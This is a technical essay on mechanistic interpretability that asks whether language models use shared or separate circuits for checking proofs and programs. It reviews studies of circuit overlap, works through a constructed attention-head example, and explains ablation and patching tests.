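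Bushnaq and colleagues treat the spread of weights as only weak evidence that the computation is distributed. A piece can have weight in a head without much effect there, because attention depends on how queries and keys combine. The researchers also report less feature splitting than with transcoders, which would make the pieces a more stable basis for comparing domains. Reinforcement learning changes weights, so it would be especially useful to know whether checking proofs and checking programs need the same pieces. The model is too small to do much of either, and the method would first have to work on far larger ones.

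### Different circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed, changed only how common the words were, and asked whether circuits that looked different did different things.

In the researchers' copying task, the model reads five random tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. All the tokens in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a control condition that samples tokens by their frequency in the training data. The researchers drew three sets of prompts for each condition and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using the search algorithm that works backwards from the output.

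The table gives the average edge overlap (Jaccard) between circuits, and each circuit's accuracy when all other edges carry activations from a corrupted prompt.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
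| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, one circuit for rare words and one for common words share little more than a third of their edges. But two circuits from the same band hardly overlap more than that, and a circuit works almost as well on other conditions as on its own. Most of the structural difference comes from the search, which has to select among redundant edges and may select different ones each time. This result fits the theoretical claim in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that circuits with low overlap arise naturally from superposition.

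In Pythia-1.4B, circuits transferred better from rare words to common ones than the other way, a difference the averages obscure. Circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the search kept more edges for rare words.

The edges shared by all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model with more than 70M parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head, a known copying mechanism, were in the circuits for all five conditions.

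A related test is harder to interpret. The researchers added each band's specific edges to the strict core, and accuracy on other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself. They define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, yet they also report that such edges contribute almost nothing. Since the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, the added sets probably included edges that several conditions shared, which would make the good transfer less surprising.

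The most direct test of interchangeability used the full models instead of the extracted circuits. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and the rate for swaps within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. But these results come from the layer where swaps worked best, layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M and layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M. The stream may already contain the finished answer that late in the network. The swap therefore shows that later layers read answers from all bands in the same way, but it is weaker evidence about how the model found them. The shared induction heads are better evidence that the steps match.

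A method that finds no functional difference may be insensitive, so the researchers built a case where a difference existed. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt: copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads and table lookup depended on the MLP blocks. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. A circuit tested on the other rule had an accuracy of 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between the two rules' answers.

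The study also shows that coarse units can hide such differences. When the researchers kept every outgoing edge of the components in the strict core, not only the selected ones, accuracy rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. A circuit defined by its heads can therefore seem to transfer between tasks because of connections that nobody identified as part of it.

The results for subject–verb agreement were similar, although the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. Low edge overlap between proofs and programs therefore wouldn't by itself support the parallel hypothesis. These results don't support the shared hypothesis either, because copying rare words and copying common words were always likely to be the same operation. Makou and colleagues also did not test whether the features inside a component differ between bands, which they still could.

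### Equal outputs and equal steps

The main objection to this criterion is that accuracy on another condition tests outputs, so it may count any two mechanisms as the same if they give the same answers. One mechanism could check "7 + 5 = 12" by working out the sum and comparing it with 12, while another could recognise a familiar equation. They would agree almost every time on ordinary sums, but only the first would be useful for a sum the model had never seen.

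Defenders reply that the intermediate steps must match as well as the answers. To test this, an experimenter could take the sum 13 from a run on "8 + 5 = 13" and insert it into the run on "7 + 5 = 12". A model that compares the sum with the stated answer should now reject 12. A model that only recognises equations has no separate sum to replace, so the swap should not have this effect anywhere in the model. Testing across domains would require a kind of result that both domains use. For example, a proof might evaluate a formula and a program might call a function, and both could arrive at 13.

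This reply seems right, but it leaves open how finely to divide a computation into steps. Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, is a well-studied example. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues write in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that influential earlier work argued that transformers learn two disjoint mechanisms for it. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "Clock" circuit adds the two angles, while the "Pizza" circuit uses the midpoint between the two positions. If the same computation must have the same steps, these are different computations with equal outputs.

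Moisescu-Pareja et al. (2026), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied all the neurons behind a learned representation as a group instead of one at a time, and found that the representations had a similar shape across hundreds of circuits. Whether two networks perform the same steps can therefore depend on what the researcher treats as a step. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tries to define when two models share an interpretation, but comparing two domains within one model raises a further problem.

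A model could contain two copies of the same checking procedure and use one for proofs and the other for programs. Their steps would match at any level of detail, and intermediate results from one copy might work in the other after a simple translation. Under the computation criterion, the two copies are one mechanism, but the parallel hypothesis also describes this case.

Ablation can help distinguish two copies from one mechanism, since removing the weights behind the proof checker should leave an independent program checker working. The test is less conclusive in superposition, because the two copies may share some weights and damage to one may add noise to the other. Predicting the effect of training on mathematics would still require knowing whether the same weights carry out the matching steps in both domains. Location therefore matters again for this purpose, though the relevant location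 may be a piece of a weight matrix that crosses many heads.

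## How the choice of unit turns one hypothesis into another: a worked example

The four criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same attention head. The head in this section is a constructed example, simple enough that we know exactly what it does.

Ignoring normalisation, the product of its output and value matrices is

W_O W_V = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ,

where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are u₁ and u₂. If the head attends with weight α to a token whose stream vector is x, it adds

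α s₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + α s₂(v₂ · x)u₂

to the stream at the present position. It therefore has two functions: it moves whatever lies along v₁ to u₁, and whatever lies along v₂ to u₂. Let s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and α = 0.5.

Suppose earlier layers mark a faulty step by adding a vector to the stream at the step's last token. The head carries this mark to the position where the model gives its verdict, and later layers then cause the model to reject the proof or program. A mark of strength 1 along v₁ adds 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 along u₁. A mark of the same strength along v₂ adds 0.5 along u₂.

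Real heads are probably messier. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token. Excluding attention to tokens that serve only to absorb unused attention, the median head's main operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention. These operations describe which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it moves. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites more direct evidence from an analysis of the ten main features of each head in GPT-2 Small. Only about 10% of the heads had a single task.

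The assumption that the two directions are perpendicular has some support. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, whose head had to respond to 20 particular pairs of features. The features in those pairs became nearly perpendicular, which reduced interference, and lined up with the head's singular vectors. But that result concerns queries and keys, and it can't hold for every function of a head that has many. Franco and Crovella point out that a head could respond to more subspaces than its matrix has independent directions, and these could not all be perpendicular.

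### Four ways to use the head

The head's weights are the same in all four cases below. Only the signals that reach it differ.

- In the *parallel* case, the model marks faults in proofs along v₁ and faults in programs along v₂.
- In the *shared* case, it marks both along v₁.
- In the *gated* case, it also marks both along v₁, but a signal about the domain controls whether the head attends to the marked token.
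- In the *split* case, it marks both along nearly the same direction, and a sparse autoencoder has learned a separate latent for each domain.

A gate is possible because a head can attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Such a token is called an *attention sink*, and it is usually the first token of the text. The head needs somewhere to put its attention because attention weights must sum to one. Suppose the marked token and the first token both have an attention score of 2, and all other scores are negligible. Each then receives a weight of 0.5. If a domain signal raises the first token's score to 5, the weight on the marked token falls to e²/(e² + e⁵) ≈ 0.05, and the head's output drops from 1 to about 0.1. If the head did attend to the marked token, it would still move v₁ to u₁ as before.

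Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in Llama 2-7B that behaves partly like this. It is active on code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends to the first token. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions much worse on code and had little effect on the articles. The type of text can therefore switch a head on or off, but the gated hypothesis also requires that the head would perform the same operation on prose if it were switched on, which the experiment did not test.

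There are also reasons to expect gates of this kind elsewhere. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves that, in an idealised transformer under certain geometric conditions, full attention to the start token is the only way to switch a head off completely. The 2024 primer describes neurons in the MLP block before a head that control how much the head attends to the start token. A domain signal could act through neurons like these.

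### One direction under two labels

For the split case, let v = v₁ and let a be a unit vector perpendicular to both v₁ and v₂. The model marks faults in proofs with v + 0.3a and faults in programs with v − 0.3a, so the marks differ only in a small domain component. The autoencoder has one latent for each mark. Both marks have length √(1 + 0.09), so the cosine between them is

(1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.91/1.09 ≈ 0.83,

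or an angle of about 33 degrees. But the proof circuit contains only the first latent and the program circuit only the second, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.

The head doesn't read a. Both marks have a component of 1 along v₁, so the head adds 1 along u₁ in each case. The two circuits have no label in common, even though the head's output is the same for both marks.

As in the earlier example of "checking" and "code", the sparsity penalty favours combined latents like these.

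### What each unit reports

The table gives the verdict that a researcher would reach with each unit of analysis.

| Unit | Parallel | Shared | Gated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | Same | Same | Same if the gate is open in both domains | Same |
| Sparse features, by label | Different (overlap 0) | Same (overlap 1) | Same (overlap 1) | Different (overlap 0) |
| Direction | Different (90°) | Same (0°) | Same (0°) | Nearly the same (33°) |
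| Computation | Same, after translating v₁ into v₂ | Same | Same steps, but used under different conditions | Same |

Counting whole heads can't distinguish the parallel, shared and split cases. Counting labels can't distinguish the parallel case from the split one, although the marks are perpendicular in the first and nearly aligned in the second. In the split case, a researcher who counted heads would report a shared mechanism, while one who counted labels in the same network would report parallel mechanisms.

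Directions distinguish the parallel case from the split case, but not the shared case from the gated case. Matching latents by direction would also help in the split case, since a cosine of 0.83 exceeds the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used. But the researcher must estimate a direction for each domain separately, because the whole subspace that the head can read contains both v₁ and v₂ in every case, and comparing it with itself would always give an angle of zero.

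The computation criterion counts the parallel case as one mechanism because both functions move a fault mark to the verdict.

The entry for features in the gated case depends on how the researcher defines the circuit. The v₁ latent is active at the faulty line of a program whether or not the head attends to that line. If the definition requires a latent to affect the answer as well as be active, v₁ belongs to the program circuit only when the gate is open.

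### Why a small effect in the other domain is not enough

Ablating v₁ instead of the whole head would settle the parallel case only if v₁ and v₂ were exactly perpendicular. Directions in superposition are not, so ablating v₁ can also affect a mark along v₂.

Suppose v₁ and v₂ have a cosine of 0.2. Removing the part of a program's mark that lies along v₁ leaves

v₂ − (v₁ · v₂)v₁ = v₂ − 0.2v₁.

The readout of this vector along v₂ is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Ablating the direction for proofs therefore lowers the signal for programs by 4%, even though the model uses a different direction for each. In general, the fraction lost is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

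Comparing the 4% loss with the effect of removing random directions would not show that it comes from interference. Removing a random direction from GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream would lower the readout by 1/768, or about 0.13%, on average. The 4% loss is about thirty times as large, so it could easily be statistically significant without being evidence of sharing.

The loss can also exceed 4%. Because of the overlap, a program's mark has a component of 0.2 along v₁, which the head turns into 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2 along u₁. If later layers added the signals along u₁ and u₂, the total would fall from 0.7 to 0.48 after the ablation, a loss of 31%. It is therefore better to calculate the loss expected from the overlap and the head's strengths, and check whether the observed loss exceeds it.

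Graded effects like these also occur in practice. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), one head responded most strongly to a task of recalling an entity's attribute, with a z-score of 46, but it also had z-scores of 40 on a related task and 18 on each of two others. A z-score measures how far a result lies from a chance baseline, so it can be large even when the effect is modest. For example, two heads in the same paper had gains of only 0.32 and 0.40 on number comparison, with z-scores of 79.5 and 46.2. Small differences are also easy to miss. The transfer test by Makou and colleagues could reliably detect an advantage for a circuit's own condition only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

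### What training could change

Now suppose reinforcement learning improves the model's checking. It could raise s₁ alone, raise both strengths, or sharpen the head's attention to marked tokens. With v₁ and v₂ perpendicular again, the table shows how much signal the head contributes after each change, which is also how much ablating the head would remove.

| Change | Proofs | Programs, parallel case | Programs, shared case |
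|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| s₁ rises from 2 to 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| s₁ and s₂ both rise by half | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Attention to the mark rises from 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

In the parallel case, training on mathematics alone would tend to produce the first change. If we treat W_O W_V as a single trainable matrix, plain gradient descent changes it by a multiple of gxᵀ, where x is the vector the head reads and g is the gradient at its output. If x lies along v₁, multiplying this change by v₂ gives zero, so the response to faults in programs stays the same. If the cosine between v₁ and v₂ were 0.2 instead of zero, raising s₁ by 1 would add 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1 along u₁ when the head read a program's mark.

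Attention is different because the head has only one set of attention weights at each position, and both functions use it. If the head uses the same queries and keys for proofs and programs, training on proofs can sharpen its attention on programs too. Performance on programs would then improve even though the two functions remained separate.

Suppose a researcher reports that the same head became more important in both domains after training. This rules out the parallel case with a rise in s₁ alone. It is consistent with the parallel case if both strengths rose or attention sharpened, and with the shared and split cases under any of the three changes. In the gated case, either a stronger operation or a wider gate for programs could explain it. The head itself might not have changed, since its importance would also rise if later layers came to depend more on its output or if backup heads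 became weaker.

Raising s₁ by half is a stylised change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leaves the singular values of weight matrices almost unchanged and rotates their leading directions less than supervised fine-tuning does. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, in a representative layer of Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning rotated the leading directions by less than half a degree, compared with more than 10 degrees for supervised fine-tuning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found a similar contrast in activations.

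Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, agree that singular values hardly change but report much larger rotations, of 25 to 30 degrees and more, with no clear difference between the two kinds of training. I would give the other results more weight because this paper is an early draft that still contains unresolved notes to co-authors. Either way, real training seems to make many small adjustments instead of increasing one strength.

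Some of these adjustments could connect functions that used to be separate. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the update in terms of the original matrix's singular directions. One part of the update rescales existing pairs, as when s₁ rises, and the other adds connections between pairs. In our head, such a connection would be a term mu₁v₂ᵀ, which writes a program's mark along the direction for proofs. Training on both domains could therefore turn the parallel case into a partly shared one. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, keeping both parts worked better than keeping either alone.

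*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) attributes most of the improvement in reasoning to the largest rank-one part of the update, meaning a single pair of input and output directions, and describes it as a switch that activates reasoning. This finding doesn't distinguish between training that opened a gate, as the switch description suggests, and training that strengthened the operation behind the gate, because raising s₁ is also a rank-one change.

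### Interventions that separate the cases

Three interventions together can distinguish the cases. The table gives the predictions for the head with perpendicular v₁ and v₂. The predictions for the gated case apply when the gate is initially closed for programs.

| Intervention | Parallel | Shared | Gated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove v₁ from what the head reads | The model misses faults in proofs only | It misses faults in both domains | It misses faults in proofs; programs change only once the gate is open | It misses faults in both domains |
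| Copy the amount along v₁ from a faulty proof into a correct program | The model still accepts the program, unless the experimenter copies into v₂ instead | It rejects the program | It rejects the program only once the gate is open | It rejects the program |
| Make the head attend to the faulty line of a program as it does in proofs | Any gain remains after removing v₁ | Little change, since the head already attends to it | The model catches the fault, but not if v₁ is also removed | Little change, since the head already attends to it |

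**Ablating the direction.** The experimenter replaces x with x − v₁(v₁ · x) when computing the head's values, which has the same effect as deleting s₁u₁v₁ᵀ from its weights. Other components still receive the original vector. In a real model, GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues switched predictions between "he" and "she" by changing the strength of individual directions.

This test also separates the shared and split cases if the experimenter compares the effect of removing a latent with the effect of removing its direction. Setting the proof latent to zero has no effect on programs, because it isn't active there, but removing its direction from a program's mark lowers the component along v by 0.91/1.09, or about 83%. A researcher who only switched latents off would conclude that the mechanisms were parallel.

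Swapping the content along v₁ is an interchange intervention. In the parallel case, it could still make the model reject the program through a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe. Ablating v₁ would reveal this, because the model would still catch every real fault it caught before.

A further problem arises if the experimenter searches for the direction instead of knowing it in advance. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a two-dimensional example. Suppose changing the input moves the activation by (1, 0), and the output depends on the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole activation then changes the output by 1. Copying only the part along a direction at 22.5 degrees to the first axis changes it by 1.21, because this leaves out the perpendicular part, which would change the output by −0.21. The larger effect comes from moving the second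 coordinate, which the input never changes, so it doesn't show that the direction isolates the content more cleanly.

To first order, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so we can use the effect of copying the whole activation as a reference without any search. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained with the usual objective for distributed alignment search had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The excess largely disappeared when they instead trained the directions to match the whole activation's effect. So if a learned swap from proofs to programs has a larger effect than copying the whole activation, the excess is not evidence of sharing.

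The experimenter should also freeze the attention patterns from the program run during the swap. A head computes its keys and values from the same vector, so changing the content at a token can change how much attention that token receives. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the effect of copying the whole activation. Without this control, a swap meant to transfer content could open the gate, making the gated case look like the shared one.

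**Manipulating the gate.** The experimenter changes only the attention weights and leaves s₁u₁v₁ᵀ and the mark alone. Merullo and colleagues did something similar when they made the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium attend to the wrong colours. Blocking attention to the first token would be a worse test, because the blocked weight moves to other tokens. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off, in the layers tested. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) adds that other tokens, such as punctuation marks, may also absorb attention, so a head may have several gates. Setting the weight on the faulty line directly is therefore safer.

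If that makes the model catch the fault, the experimenter still has to remove v₁ and see whether the improvement disappears, because in the parallel case more attention would also help with programs, but by carrying more of the signal along v₂. The experimenter could then copy only the domain signal from a proof run into a program run to test whether this signal normally controls the gate.

In a real model, several heads may carry the mark to the verdict, so the ablation should include all of them, and the gate test should set their attention at the same time.

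## Whether overlap between circuits is evidence of shared reasoning

The constructed head was simple enough that we knew what it did. For a real model, researchers often have only two lists of units and the overlap between them. To interpret the overlap, we need to know how large it would be if the two circuits were unrelated.

Suppose a model has N units and each circuit is a random selection of a fraction q of them. On average, the circuits share q²N units and contain 2qN − q²N different units between them, so the expected Jaccard overlap is about

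J ≈ q²N / (2qN − q²N) = q / (2 − q).

The overlap expected by chance is 0.1/1.9 ≈ 0.053 for circuits that contain 10% of the units and about 0.18 for circuits that contain 30%. An overlap of 0.15 is therefore nearly three times chance for the smaller circuits but below chance for the larger ones.

The formula assumes that a search is equally likely to pick any unit, which is far from true when the units are heads and MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. In the circuits that Li and Subramani extracted from it with one common method, about 22 of roughly 23 components were MLP blocks. Any two selections of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18, even if the tasks are unrelated.

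The table shows how much this matters. The values are approximate, calculated from the average circuit sizes in their study.

| Model | Chance, all components equally likely | Chance, given the numbers of heads and blocks | Observed between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The overlap in Gemma-2-2B is about fifteen times the simple baseline but only slightly above the adjusted one. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap is about twice the adjusted baseline, so that baseline does not account for all of it.

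### Parts that every task needs

Overlap above even a fair baseline for chance shows only that the two circuits are related, not that they share any reasoning, because some parts of a model may be necessary for every task. Suppose every task uses the same eight components to turn tokens into usable representations and keep track of positions, plus two components that no other task uses. Any two circuits then share 8 of their 12 combined components, an overlap of about 0.67, even if one checks a proof and the other names a capital city.

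*Beyond Patching* reports such a set of parts in GPT-2 Small. Nine attention heads, all in the first three layers, were important for most of 12 tasks, which included choosing a later year, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a capital. Restoring only the directions associated with these heads increased the right answer's lead on every task, by 0.86 to 4.51 logits. Later heads were more selective. The set for country facts increased the lead by 0.59 and 0.82 logits on the two country tasks and changed it by at most 0.11 on the other ten.

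A comparison between proofs and programs therefore needs unrelated tasks as a control. If the proof circuit overlaps as much with the circuit for capitals as with the one for programs, the overlap is not evidence of anything specific to checking.

### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani centred their study on this control. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They tested five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B.

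They scored whole components and single MLP neurons with two methods. The first was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), described earlier, which they used to score nodes. The second was *relevance patching* (RelP), which also multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but calculates the gradient with modified rules designed to preserve the total attribution from layer to layer.

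For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the top 10% of units. The *task circuit* S then contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits C₁, C₂, and so on. Two measures describe the result. The first is *reuse*, which measures consistency within a task:

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

If an example's circuit has 20 units and 17 of them are in the task circuit, that example contributes 0.85. The second is the *specificity gap*:

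gap for task A = drop in accuracy on A after ablating A's circuit − average drop on A after ablating each other task's circuit.

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 35 points on average, the gap is 25 points. A gap near zero means ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit does.

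| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but barely specific, and neuron circuits are the reverse. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

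Li and Subramani also split pairs of component circuits into shared and unshared parts. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the unshared components damaged performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. So subtracting the shared part from a circuit may not leave the mechanism that distinguishes the task.

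Sparse features seemed a good candidate for a unit that is both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested them in Gemma-2-2B with existing sparse autoencoders. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, while components had no gap. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the features' advantage over neurons in reuse came from addition. The one clear advantage of the feature circuits was their smaller size, with about 226 features on average compared with 2,242 neurons.

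Results from the indirect-object task show why low reuse is a problem. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own most important features made the correct name over 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A list of features common to most proofs could likewise describe how people write proofs and omit the features that detect the error.

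The same problem affects specificity, because most of the tasks had their own prompt format, and neurons that respond to the format could make a circuit look specific to the task. Format can't fully explain the low overlap, though, since the colour question and the ARC questions were all multiple choice and their neuron circuits still overlapped very little. The two ARC sets, which share a source as well as a format, were the only pair with much overlap (0.35 to 0.56).

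### How much the component result shows

The near-zero gap for components has an explanation that has little to do with shared mechanisms. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 MLP blocks. A model without any MLP blocks will probably fail at every task, and one without most of them won't do much better. If ablating any one of the six circuits breaks the model, the gap will be close to zero even when the tasks use those blocks in quite different ways.

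The results for RelP are consistent with this explanation. In the two Gemma models, its circuits contained half of the MLP blocks or fewer, and the gap was about 13 points. In the other three models, the circuits usually contained more than half, and the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1. The comparison covers only five models, which also differ in other ways, but it suggests that the size of the ablation affects the apparent specificity.

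To test whether a circuit matters at all, Li and Subramani compared ablating it with removing a random set of the same number of heads and blocks from outside the circuit. This comparison is impossible when a circuit contains every block, because no blocks remain outside it.

The overlap between two circuits also depends on the methods used to find them. When Li and Subramani applied RelP and EAP-IG to the same task, the two component circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on average. When they applied EAP-IG to two different tasks, the circuits overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method made more difference than changing the task. Someone who found a proof circuit with RelP and a program circuit with EAP-IG could therefore report a low overlap that came entirely from the change of method. For neuron circuits, the two methods overlapped by 0.16 on the same task, and different tasks overlapped slightly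 less, as they should if overlap depends more on the task than on the method.

The main limitation for our question is that all six tasks involve a short answer to a short prompt, and none is generative or requires several steps. Checking a proof requires a model to keep track of earlier claims and often to write out intermediate work, which might depend more on selective heads and less on general processing. The models also have at most about 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct. Li and Subramani acknowledge both limitations.

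Another, more favourable reading is that the overlap is real reuse. Models may learn a small set of operations that many tasks need, such as retrieving a token or linking two items, and this may be part of why they generalise. A lack of specificity would then be a finding about the model rather than a failure of the method.

Their case study of Llama-3.2-3B gives this reading some support. The six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads behaved as an attention sink. Another, head 15.18, sent 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in the indirect-object task. It seems to find the tokens that matter in each task, which could be a single operation that the model reuses, but we'd need to know what information it retrieves to be sure. The researchers left the MLP blocks for later work.

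Li and Subramani object that earlier studies of circuit reuse did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This is a fair objection to the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found. It is a weaker objection to their intervention on the inhibition heads, because no one could have predicted its effect on the mover heads from a list of generally useful components.

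### Several faithful circuits for one task

High overlap can be misleading, and so can low overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes experiments in which one model has several circuits for the same task, with few edges in common.

Most of the experiments used GPT-2 Small. The search trains a mask to select edges that can perform the task when all others are set to zero, and without which the model fails. Repeat searches penalized selecting edges that an earlier circuit had used. For the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both had 100% accuracy. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 0.041, compared with about 0.019 for random circuits of these sizes. Across nine benchmarks covering that task, grammar and code documentation, such pairs overlapped by 0.041 to 0.110.

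The penalty accounts for much of this difference. When the researchers changed only the random starting point, pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.185 to 0.264. This is still low for two circuits that perform the same task in the same model, but it is more than ten times the overlap expected by chance.

Other search methods were also unstable. The algorithm that works backwards from the output has to test the heads within a layer in some order. Across runs that differed only in that order, the circuits contained 608 different edges in total, of which 174 appeared in every run.

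The circuits also had less room to differ when they had to reproduce more of the model's behaviour to count as faithful. With a third method, the least similar pair overlapped by 0.340 when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap was 0.064 when circuits only had to prefer the right name.

### Why the sums can coincide

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. It assumes that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the output on a given prompt, so a circuit's output is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. Two different sets of edges can then have the same sum.

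In this example with four edges, each number is an edge's contribution to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, so the model is correct if the sum is positive.

| Edges | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a + b | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| c + d | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All four | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The circuits {a, b} and {c, d} share no edges but give identical results on the first two prompts. On those prompts, both give the same answer as the full model, although the answer's lead is only half as large. Requiring a circuit to match the model's answers therefore allows more alternatives than requiring it to match the model's probabilities. The third prompt distinguishes the two circuits because {a, b} gives the wrong answer.

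In larger models, coincidences like this become unavoidable if there are few enough prompts. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of 40 edges. If we can distinguish 1,000 values of the lead on each of three prompts, there are only a billion possible combinations, so many of the circuits must give the same results. The paper extends this counting argument to show that, if enough circuits fall into the same group, at least two of them have low overlap.

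With a fourth prompt, there are a trillion combinations and the guarantee disappears. The guarantee is also limited in GPT-2 Small, which the proof models as having 156 removable terms (one for each head and MLP block). At 1,000 values per prompt, counting alone guarantees a coincidence for at most 15 prompts. For circuits of 1,000 individual edges, the guarantee would extend to several hundred prompts, but it is harder to defend the assumption that contributions are fixed, because an edge's contribution depends on which earlier edges remain.

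Counting shows only that the circuits agree with each other, but the argument also requires them to agree with the full model. The paper assumes that a circuit's logits stay close enough to the model's that the top answer doesn't change. The theory therefore makes it plausible that a task has many faithful circuits, but the evidence comes mainly from the experiments.

Superposition has a limited role in this argument. The proof relies on many contributions adding up to one output, and it would hold even if every component had only one function. Polysemantic components are a separate reason to distrust overlap.

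### Whether the alternatives are separate mechanisms

The experiments in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* show that the second indirect-object circuit can do the task when the rest of the network is switched off. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the alternative circuits are active together when the model runs normally. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but the second circuit doesn't take over, and accuracy falls to 46%, about what we would expect from guessing between the two names. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only without interference from the other edges left in the network.

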